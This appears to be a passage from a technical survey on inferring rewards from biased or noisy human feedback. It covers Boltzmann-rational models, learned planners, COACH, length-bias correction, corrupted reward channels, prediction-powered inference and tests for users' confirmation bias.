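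Chan and colleagues measure this with the mutual information between the reward parameters $\theta$ and the policy $d(\theta)$ that the person follows,

$$I(\theta;d(\theta))=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid d(\theta)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the average amount by which seeing the whole policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They prove that in some environments a rational person's policy reveals nothing, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies the reward completely. As with noisy raters, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the reward gaps are, provided we know $\beta$.

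Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely rewards and three planning horizons. They used one algorithm to measure the information gained and another to produce a single estimate of the reward.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained (of a possible 1.39) | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Return from using the inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
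| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

At the longest horizon, the driver merged between the other cars under all four rewards. At the shorter ones, a driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road. The information figures match this closely, since splitting four rewards into two pairs yields 0.69 and separating one from the other three yields 0.56.

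The extra information is useful mainly when the learner applies the reward in a different environment, because rewards that give a rational person the same policy share a best policy in the original one. (In the driving test, return improved even in the original task, but there the inference was only approximate.)

The benefit also disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For example, when the short-sighted person in the grid world walks to the nearby reward, a learner that assumes they can see both rewards infers that the nearby one is worth almost as much as the distant one. The learner becomes confident in this false conclusion, and Chan and colleagues' measure penalises confident errors heavily.

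They found that a roughly correct model often avoids this. A learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength often beat one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person in fact planned a fixed number of steps ahead. This is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorem that a slightly wrong discount factor can mislead a learner badly. Their theorem covers the worst case over all rewards, while the simulations average over a few dozen. Neither result shows how often a real person's bias is close to one of the types on the list, because every person in these experiments was simulated.

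### Learning the bias from data

A learner could try to discover the bias instead of choosing it from a list. Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn how people plan. This can't work if the planner is unrestricted, so they added two assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Someone who consistently tries to get as little reward as possible also fits this assumption, so they added the second to rule that out, and tried two versions of it.

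Both versions use a differentiable planner, a network $f_\theta$ that receives a map $w$ and a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. Its output changes smoothly with both its parameters $\theta$ and the reward. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch with the person's policy $\pi$, gradient descent can therefore solve either of two problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w,R),\pi\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_R\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w,R),\pi\big).$$

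The first finds a way of planning that fits a known reward, and the second finds a reward that fits a known way of planning.

The network is a value iteration network. Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly. On a grid, the new value of a square depends only on its neighbours, so each round spreads information about a reward one square further. Image-recognition networks perform the same kind of calculation on neighbouring pixels, so a similar network can carry out ten rounds while learning from data what each round should compute.

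The first algorithm assumes that we know the reward in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the other tasks. The second algorithm assumes that people are close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

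Shah and colleagues tried both algorithms on 8,000 simulated policies in grids of 14 by 14 squares. They gave the first algorithm the rewards behind 7,000 of these policies. The simulated people were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. They simulated each type with and without Boltzmann noise. The table gives the true reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that an optimal planner obtains using the inferred reward function. Each figure is an average over the six types.

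| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes optimal people | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational people | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learns the bias from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, learns the bias from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal people | 96 | 48 |

Learning the bias is the safer choice if we don't know whether people's behaviour is noisy, because each fixed assumption does badly either with noise or without it. But for people without noise, learning the bias does no better than assuming they are optimal, and an exact planner does better than any of the networks. For an optimal person, the exact planner obtained 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners obtained between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that planning with an imperfect network loses far more than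 learning the bias gains.

That conclusion fits the first column better than the second. With noisy people, the learned planners beat the exact one by a wide margin because the exact one assumed almost no noise. A fairer test would compare them with an exact planner that assumes the right amount of noise, but the experiment doesn't include one.

The near-optimal start was essential. When Shah and colleagues removed it and fitted the planner and rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards yielded only 3% of the maximum on average. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do. On new maps with the same rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, against 62% and 64% for the two algorithms and 26% for the exact planner, which had recovered the reward almost perfectly. (Accuracy is low partly because several actions are often equally good.) This result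 fits Christiano's argument that a model can predict a person well without identifying what they want. A developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that inferred the worst reward.

Both algorithms fail if people plan differently in different tasks. Shah and colleagues think this is likely when the tasks aren't variations on one another, since people have habits specific to each. The first algorithm also fails if the rewards it treats as known are wrong, and the second if the person is far from optimal.

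### What a trainer's silence means

Trainers' feedback habits can also distort the reward. Some trainers praise freely, while others speak up only when something goes wrong. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) estimates these habits together with the trainer's preferred action.

Their model places the actions on a line, for instance the brightness settings of a lamp. If $\lambda$ is the trainer's preferred action and the agent chooses $a$, the probabilities of praise and criticism are

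$$p_+=\mu_+\,e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad p_-=\mu_-\Big[1-(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2}\Big],$$

and otherwise the trainer stays silent. Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ describe how readily the trainer praises and criticises, $\sigma$ how tolerant they are of near misses, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that leaves some chance of criticism even for the best action.

With $\sigma=1$, a trainer who rarely praises ($\mu_+=0.1$) but nearly always objects to a bad choice ($\mu_-=0.9$) stays silent about 90% of the time after the preferred action and about 21% of the time after an action two settings away. Silence from this trainer is therefore a sign of approval. If we swap the two rates, it becomes a sign of disapproval. A learner that gives silence a fixed value of zero learns nothing from it in either case.

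The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it holds $\sigma$ fixed and finds the preferred actions that best explain the feedback, averaging over possible values of $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Then it holds the preferred actions fixed and adjusts $\sigma$. He and colleagues report that this did better than earlier methods with simulated and human trainers, including 40 people who taught a virtual dog to catch rats.

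The model assumes that praise peaks at the action the trainer really wants. If a trainer consistently praises a setting that is one step too bright, the algorithm infers that they want that setting. It can correct for how a trainer expresses a preference, but it cannot distinguish a mistaken preference from a correct one.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

People also change their standards as the learner improves. A parent may applaud a child's first metre on a bicycle and say nothing about the same metre a year later. A learner that treats this feedback as a reward to collect has two problems, the first of which occurs even if the trainer's standards never change.

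In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through the garden. After each move, people could respond with anything from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up the responses along a loop in which the dog walks up the path towards the house and returns through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.2. A reward-maximising dog would never leave this loop, which is the same problem that Knox and Stone found.

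When asked, 92% of these trainers said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four bouts of praise to no response at all, so they had not misjudged what dogs like. They gave the feedback anyway, which suggests that they meant it as a comment on each move and expected the dog to take it that way. About half the trainers rewarded moves that were correct for the task. Most of the rest rewarded any move along the path, even one away from the house, which creates loops that are still easier to exploit. Only one person's feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

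The obvious fix is to treat feedback as a judgment of the action, so that the learner repeats praised actions and ignores total feedback. TAMER, an earlier algorithm by Knox and Stone, does roughly this. It learns to predict the trainer's response to each action and picks the action with the best predicted response. But it assumes that the same action always deserves the same response.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this assumption is false. They told participants that a virtual dog was bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to the first step of that round was:

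| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
| --- | --- |
| Bad (walked through the green squares) | +9.8 |
| Alright (took this same route) | −18.3 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback approximates the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

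where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ all along. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of +5. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the advantage of the middle action is −5. The advantage of the best action falls from 10 to 0 over the same period, so a trainer who follows this rule gradually stops praising it.

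The experiment supports the general idea better than the formula. Under the formula, a dog that always takes the same route gains no advantage by taking it again, so feedback in the second row should be about 0 and feedback in the third row should be the most negative. But the average feedback in the second row was clearly below zero and did not differ significantly from the third row. Participants seem to have compared the dog's behavior partly with its past behavior and partly with what they wanted it to do.

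If feedback does equal the advantage, a learner can use it without ever estimating a reward. The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and receiving feedback $f$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. To see where this leads, replace $f$ by the advantage and average over the actions that the policy might take:

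$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-V^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining term, averaged over the states the agent visits, is the direction in which expected return rises fastest. COACH therefore moves towards a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may be better.

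Since $V^\pi(s)$ drops out, the trainer doesn't have to estimate it correctly. If their idea of the agent's usual performance in a state is out of date, they will be too kind or too harsh to every action there by the same amount, and this error cancels on average. They do need a fair idea of how the agent will behave after the action, because $Q^\pi$ depends on it. People may be good at this. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people each trained one dog over eight days, and their judgements of the dog's skill had an average correlation of 0.93 with how reliably it was actually acting.

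MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the researchers trained TAMER with many rapid rewards to stay still near a ball, and with other rewards to drive towards a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing so, it drove off. The small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still. COACH can't make this mistake, because any positive feedback strengthens the action. The trainer in these tests was one of the researchers and knew how to use the algorithm's strengths, so the tests show what COACH can do but are weak evidence of how well it would work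 for an ordinary user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to an agent that learns from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

COACH corrects only for a moving standard. With the flattery bonus from the business-plan example, the flattering answer would get more positive feedback than the blunt one at every stage of training, so COACH would learn to flatter.

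Language-model developers mostly avoid the moving standard by asking raters to compare two answers to the same prompt. The rater's current standard shifts both scores equally, so it cancels, like any other offset that depends only on the prompt. It could still matter for developers who pool scalar ratings from several generations of a model. If raters expect more of each new generation, they might give the same answer 8 out of 10 when it comes from an early model and 6 when it comes from a later one. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings would learn an average that reflects neither standard.

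### Taking length out of the reward

Methods that correct for length or formatting put raters' taste for these features into the feedback model. The simplest splits the reward into quality $q$ and a bonus for length $\ell$, so that the log-odds that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ are

$$q(y)-q(y')+w\,\big(\ell(y)-\ell(y')\big).$$

After fitting both parts to the comparisons, the developer throws away the length term and trains the policy on $q$ alone.

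If $q$ is a flexible network, the comparisons can't determine the split between quality $q$ and length bias $w\,\ell$, because adding $c\,\ell$ to $q$ and subtracting $c$ from $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged, for any $c$. The developer has to choose a split by assumption. A convenient assumption is that quality is uncorrelated with length, but this attributes the whole statistical effect of length to the raters' bias, including the part that exists because longer answers are better.

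Subtracting the average advantage of longer answers can also remove real differences in quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters compare answers of 200 words with answers of 400 words. In half the cases, the additional 200 words supply missing steps, which makes the longer answer better by 1.2. In the other half, they are padding and add nothing. Raters give the longer answer a bonus of 0.4 either way. The learned advantage of the longer answer is then 1.6 or 0.4, and the correction subtracts the average, 1.0, from both.

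| Advantage of the longer answer | Missing steps supplied | Padding only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1.2 | 0 |
| Learned reward, uncorrected | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Quality assumed uncorrelated with length | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Network trained to score padded copies equally | 1.6 | 0 |
| Raters' measured bonus subtracted | 1.2 | 0 |

The uncorrected reward is wrong by 0.4 in both columns, and the correction makes it wrong by 0.6 in the other direction. In general, this correction reduces the error only if the raters' bonus for length is larger than the real average benefit of length. It can also reverse a correct ranking. If some missing steps were worth only 0.5, raters would rate the complete answer 0.9 higher, but after the correction the incomplete answer would score 0.1 higher.

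The developer can do better by deliberately changing an answer's length, which is the idea behind causal and counterfactual reward models. A person or another language model makes the answer longer without adding content, so the two versions differ only in length.

There are two ways to use these pairs, with different results. One is to train the reward model to score both versions equally. This requires no further human labels and removes the incentive to pad, but the original labels still contain the length bonus. When an answer is longer because it supplies missing steps, raters favour it by 1.6, and a model trained to ignore length attributes all of that to the steps. The model therefore overvalues the content that usually comes with length, as the fourth row of the table shows.

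The other way is to have people compare the two versions. In the example, they would choose the padded one 60% of the time, since $\sigma(0.4)=0.60$, so their choices measure the bonus directly. The developer can then subtract 0.4 for every additional 200 words and recover the true reward in both columns. This works if the bonus is the same for useful words as for padding. If raters skim padding but are impressed by detail, the bonus is larger for detail, and the correction will be too small for answers whose extra words are useful.

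Every version assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on the removed feature once everything else is fixed. For length, this is only roughly true. Padding wastes readers' time, so it should probably lower the reward, but the same facts may be easier to follow in 300 words than in 100. We can't determine from comparisons whether a preference for the longer version is a bias or good judgement. Somebody has to decide that before training, and the decision may differ between a legal contract and a text message.

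The assumption is safer for font than for flattery, which is harder to separate from content. In the business-plan example, the developer could rewrite the blunt answer in a warmer tone, keeping its warning, and compare the two versions to measure how much raters like a warm tone. But the flattering answer also tells the user that the plan is sound. Changing that claim changes the content, and the developer can't tell whether raters were wrong to prefer it without knowing whether the plan is sound.

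## Trusted references, independent sources and deliberate tests

An accountant who has checked the business plan can say whether it is sound, and therefore whether raters were wrong to prefer the answer that praised it. An outside check like this can settle what the labels alone can't, provided it doesn't share the raters' bias.

### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues' shower robot could learn about the shower only while standing in it. With decoupled feedback, the agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about a randomly chosen state $s'$, possibly $s$ itself. The report is blank if the agent can't judge $s'$ from $s$. A corrupt state may give false reports about any state, while a safe state gives only true reports and blanks.

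Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports from state 1 about states 1 and 2 | Reports from state 2 about states 1 and 2 | Possible true rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0, blank | blank, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only the rewards (1, 0), because they would mean that both states are corrupt. With decoupled feedback, both states give the same reports, so a false report would again mean that both states are corrupt. The agent can therefore be sure of both rewards.

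Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for environments where at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent can learn the true reward of $s'$ if it can observe $s'$ from at least one safe state, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote of their reports. Among $2q+1$ reports, at most $q$ are false, so at least $q+1$ are true and agree with one another. With only $2q$ reports, $q$ false ones could produce a tie.

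In the earlier example with ten rooms, rooms 1 and 10 were corrupt, and room 10 showed a reward of 1 when its true reward was 0.1. If the agent can observe room 10's reward from five different rooms, at least three of the five observations will be 0.1. An agent that moved between the rooms at random would need about 520 steps on average to observe every room's reward from every room.

The Bayesian agent that settled in room 10 and lost 0.9 a step now does well too. Its average regret falls to zero over time, because some policy first collects the reports and then acts on the true rewards. If the Bayesian agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in any world it considered possible, that policy would eventually have a higher expected true reward. This can't happen, because the Bayesian agent by definition picks the policy with the highest expected true reward.

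Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's conditions only when there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think two other methods could realistically meet them. In one, a supervisor can evaluate situations while the agent is back in the lab, where its sensors work. In the other, the agent learns values from stories, which can describe almost any situation and which it can hear almost anywhere.

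Watching a person act is less reliable, because their actions mostly concern states they can easily reach. In one of the paper's examples, the agent sees a person repeatedly try to stay in a state and succeed half the time. The person may want to stay but often fail, or they may want to leave but often fail, with the agent misreading what they are doing. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the other state provides no evidence about what the person wants. If the second explanation is true, an agent that trusts its own perception will stay where the person doesn't want to be.

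### Why a shared bias survives a vote

If a sensor gives false readings in the shower, whatever it is measuring, but works in the kitchen, its errors depend on where it is, so it is reasonable to assume that most states give true reports. That assumption is harder to justify for raters who like flattery, because their bias depends on the answer and can affect their ratings anywhere.

If 73% of raters prefer the flattering answer, a majority vote among five of them picks it 87% of the time, and a vote among a hundred almost always does. In the theorem's terms, every source is corrupt, so the number of sources can never exceed $2q$. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem also applies to decoupled feedback if corruption is unlimited, and they suggest that errors from irrational people need different assumptions.

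A second source is worth having when its errors have different causes from the first's. One person who has seen the company's accounts can add much more than five extra raters from the same pool.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

Such people are expensive, and a developer may be able to afford only a few hundred of their judgements. Suppose there are many business plans like the one in the example, each with a blunt, correct answer and a flattering, wrong one. Cheap raters label $N$ comparisons. Experts who are indifferent to flattery label $n$ others, chosen at random from the same population, and cheap raters label those too. Let $f=1$ if the cheap rater picks the flattering answer and $y=1$ if the expert does. We want to know $\theta$, the share of comparisons in which experts would pick the flattering answer. The estimate is the cheap average minus the average gap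 between cheap and expert labels on the checked sample:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j).$$

Its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f]-(\mathbb{E}[f]-\mathbb{E}[y])=\mathbb{E}[y]=\theta$, however biased the cheap labels are. In the example, cheap raters pick the flattering answer 73% of the time and experts 27%, so the expected gap is 0.46 and the correction gives

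$$0.73-0.46=0.27.$$

The variance of the estimate is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/N+\mathrm{Var}(f-y)/n$. If cheap raters and experts make mistakes independently, $\mathrm{Var}(f-y)=0.73\times0.27+0.27\times0.73=0.39$. With 500 checks and a very large number of cheap labels, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.39/500}=0.028$. The 95% interval is about 0.21 to 0.33, well below a half, so the developer can conclude that the blunt answer is better. Under Bradley–Terry, a share of 0.27 also recovers the true reward difference of −1.

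But in this example the developer would do better to discard the cheap labels, because the 500 expert labels alone have a standard error of only $\sqrt{0.27\times0.73/500}=0.020$. The expert labels are what remove the bias, and the cheap labels only add noise.

Cheap labels help when they predict which comparisons the experts will decide one way and which the other. A weight $\lambda$ lets the developer use them only as far as they do:

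$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_j\right).$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the estimate above, and at $\lambda=0$ it uses only expert labels. With unlimited cheap labels, the best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The variance is then $1-\rho^2$ times that of the expert-only estimate, where $\rho$ is the correlation between cheap and expert labels. If cheap and expert labels are independent, the best weight is zero.

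Suppose instead that a language model judges a varied set of comparisons, and that experts pick the flattering answer in half of them. The model wrongly picks the flattering answer in one comparison in ten and agrees with the experts in the rest. Then $\rho^2=2/3$, and 500 expert labels with the correction are as informative as 1,500 without it.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who published the basic method in 2023 and the adjustable weight in 2024, and lists many recent uses in evaluating AI systems. The savings are limited when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that, in this case, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half, even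 with unlimited labels from the judge.

### Correcting the training loss

A reward model needs more than one average, because it has to score answers to many different prompts. The same correction works on its training loss. If $\ell(r;z)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of reward function $r$ on a comparison with label $z$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(r;f_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(r;y_j)-\ell(r;f_j)\big].$$

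For any fixed $r$, its expected value is the loss that expert labels would give on the whole population.

Training changes $r$, however, and a flexible network can make the second sum arbitrarily negative. Let $d_j$ be the reward difference that the network assigns to checked comparison $j$. The bracket simplifies to $(f_j-y_j)\,d_j$, so wherever the expert and the cheap rater disagree, the network can keep lowering the loss by making $d_j$ more extreme in the expert's direction. The term for the same comparison in the large dataset can't prevent this, because its weight is only $1/N$. The correction therefore needs a reward model constrained to give similar answers similar scores, or some other limit on extreme scores.

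Several methods from 2026 apply this kind of correction to preference learning. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a smaller set of human-labelled comparisons to correct direct preference optimisation on a large AI-labelled set. Because the two sets may contain different kinds of answers, it weights each human-labelled comparison by how common its kind is in the AI-labelled set relative to the human-labelled set.

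These weights can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the AI judge overrates flattery by 0.46 and is otherwise unbiased, and that comparisons involving flattery make up 10% of the human-labelled set but 40% of the AI-labelled one. Without weights, the estimated average gap is 0.046. Weighting each human-labelled flattery comparison by 4 and each of the others by 2/3 gives the correct value, 0.184.

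*DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction from causal inference to train image generators on synthetic preference labels. *ABC-Align* also uses an external anchor to remove the bias in machine-made labels. In a test on school mathematics problems with a language model of about 3 billion parameters, *ABC-Align* did better than the alternatives at every proportion of correct labels, with the largest advantage when correct labels were scarcest.

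Mathematics suits the method because a program can check the final answer. The framework for biased AI feedback treats human labels as the truth, which makes sense if the aim is to keep an AI judge in line with human opinion. But if people favor flattery as much as the judge does, the average gap between their labels and the judge's is zero, and the corrected share stays at 0.73. The correction moves the estimate to match the reference labels, so its value depends entirely on where those labels come from. They could come from experts with enough time, customers who have seen the consequences, or tasks with known rewards.

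### Several imperfect sources

Often no source is fully trustworthy, but each is wrong only occasionally. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse a learner in this position. In each of $K$ episodes, it compares its own behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and $M$ sources each give a label. An ideal rater would prefer the learner's behaviour with probability $p_k^*$, while source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. Every source has the same budget $\omega$ for its total deviation:

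$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m-p_k^*\big|\le\omega.$$

Regret here is the loss in the probability that an ideal rater would prefer the learner's behaviour to the reference policy's, added up over all episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms. The first term comes from noise, which more sources reduce. More sources don't reduce the second, because all of them may deviate in the same direction.

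The obvious alternative is to pool all the labels and treat them as unbiased. In the worst case, its regret is at least of order $\omega\sqrt K$, up to a maximum of order $K$. For 10,000 episodes, the formulas give:

| Sources | Deviation budget $\omega$ | Bound for their algorithm | Worst case for naive pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | 10,000 |
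| 100 | 100 | 110 | 10,000 |

Naive pooling does so badly because its margins of error account for noise but not for bias, so they can exclude the truth. The learner picks the policy that looks best within those margins, so a small bias can make it choose the wrong policy for many episodes. The algorithm of Shi, Liang and colleagues gives less weight to comparisons in regions where it has little other evidence, because a few biased labels can do the most damage there.

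None of this helps much against a permanent bias. In the business-plan example, raters deviate from the ideal by $0.73-0.27=0.46$ every time the choice comes up. The budget $\omega$ has to cover any sequence of policies the learner might follow, including one that flatters in every episode, so it is $0.46K$ even if the initial policy rarely flatters. Shi, Liang and colleagues point out that when $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, no method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero. Their result is useful for sources that become more accurate over time or make a limited number of mistakes.

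### Does it help to know where the bias is?

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) proposes a "calibration oracle" that flags the contexts where feedback is biased. This could help a developer decide where to spend a small budget for expert checks.

Gaikwad's model has two possible worlds, + and −. They differ only on a fraction $\alpha$ of contexts, called hard, where the better action in one world is the worse action in the other. On hard contexts, a label favours the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in world + and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in world −. On all other contexts the label is a coin toss. If $\gamma$ is the average reward at stake on the hard contexts, the paper claims that any learner with $n$ queries has an expected regret in one of the worlds of at least

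$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

Gaikwad claims that, with the oracle, $\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$ queries are enough to bring the expected regret down to $\eta$, and concludes that the oracle overcomes the barrier.

Our own analysis finds two problems. First, the lower bound shrinks too quickly to show that a learner without the oracle must fail. If 5% of contexts are hard and $\varepsilon=0.1$, then $\kappa=0.081$, and the bound falls to $\gamma/80$, 5% of its initial value, after about 740 queries. The guarantee for the learner with the oracle requires about 4,400 queries to reach the same regret. Second, the learner in the lower bound has to choose between only two worlds, and the theorem lets us design it for that pair. The hard contexts are the ones where the two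 reward functions differ, so this learner can already identify them and the oracle adds no information.

The second problem appears when we record labels by action. A learner has to record them this way because it doesn't know which action is truly better. For example, on one hard prompt, A is the better answer in world + and B is better in world −, again with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| | World + | World − |
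| --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer | A | B |
| Probability that the label favours the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Probability that the label favours A | 60% | 60% |

The learner sees only the last row, which is the same in both worlds. Gaikwad's $\kappa$ measures the divergence between 60% and 40%, but the observed labels have a divergence of zero, so more queries never help. Choosing A on a hard prompt loses as much in world − as choosing B loses in world +. Any policy's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to at least $\gamma$, and one of them is at least $\gamma/2$.

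This impossibility result is stronger than the one the paper claims, and it holds even with the oracle. Gaikwad's procedure takes a majority vote on the flagged prompts, and that vote favours A in both worlds. To choose correctly, the learner also has to know whether the labels on flagged prompts lean towards the better answer or away from it.

We could repair the bounds by assuming that labels favour the better answer 60% of the time in both worlds. The observed labels would then differ between the worlds, and $\kappa$ would be the right measure. But those labels would be noisy rather than biased, so a majority vote would find the better answer without an oracle.

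A flag can still save money when experts label the flagged prompts, because their labels supply the direction that the flag lacks. If 5% of prompts are biased, a random sample of 500 expert checks covers about 25 biased prompts, and the estimated gap on biased prompts has a standard error of 0.13. Using all 500 checks on correctly flagged prompts reduces the standard error to 0.03. Gaikwad suggests using adjudicated comparisons to estimate the size of the bias, and a small audit set to train the flagging device.

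The paper also suggests flagging prompts where two preference models disagree, but this would miss a bias that all raters share, because both models would learn it. The paper outlines simulations of its claims but reports no results from them.

### Testing the user

If nobody can supply correct labels, a system might learn about a person's bias by changing what happens to them and watching how they react. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study when this works. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among several options, where option $k$ succeeds with probability $\mu_k$. The user learns from experience by Thompson sampling. For each choice, the user draws one value from their probability distribution over each option's success rate and picks the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

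A user with a static bias perceives a success as a success with probability $u$, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. To this user, option $k$ appears to succeed at the rate

$$\nu_k=u\mu_k+v(1-\mu_k).$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from choices alone whether they were made by this user or by an unbiased user in a world where the success rates really are $\nu_k$. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose any given option. After choosing option $k$, each perceives a success with probability $\nu_k$, so their updated beliefs have the same distribution, and the same argument applies to the next choice.

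In one of their examples, $u=0.75$ and $v=0.15$:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real success rate for the biased user | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Success rate as the biased user perceives it | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

This bias is harmless in the long run because it preserves the ranking. But the theorem also covers $u=0.3$ and $v=0.8$, which reverse the ranking. A user with those values comes to favour the worst option, and an observer who took their choices at face value would recommend it.

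Simulations agreed with the theorem. Two kinds of statistical classifier and the best possible decision rule all identified biased users with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. But an observer who could also see the real outcomes learned which users were biased. A record of real outcomes is a trusted reference, and it removes the ambiguity without any intervention.

### Exposing confirmation bias

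Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, which depends on what the user already believes. In their model, a biased user always notices successes, but the more the user trusts an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. As a result, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users in one simulation became stuck on an option that worked half the time, although another worked 80% of the time. It is an open question whether an observer could identify this bias from choices alone.

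An observer who can interfere with the outcomes can test whether a user perceives failures correctly. When the user chooses an option they trust, the observer makes it fail several times in a row, then checks whether the user still chooses it. Suppose the user's initial belief is equivalent to five successes and one failure, counting those built into the prior, so they expect the option to work 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to work 23% of the time (5 in 22), while a user who perceived every failure as a success expects it to work 95% of the time (21 in 22).

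In simulations, this test identified users with 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds, far fewer than the 260 that the theory guarantees are enough. This version forces the user to keep choosing the same option. A gentler version interferes only when the user chooses that option freely. It took 27 rounds but forced an average of 9.6 failures on an unbiased user, compared with 16.1 in the first version.

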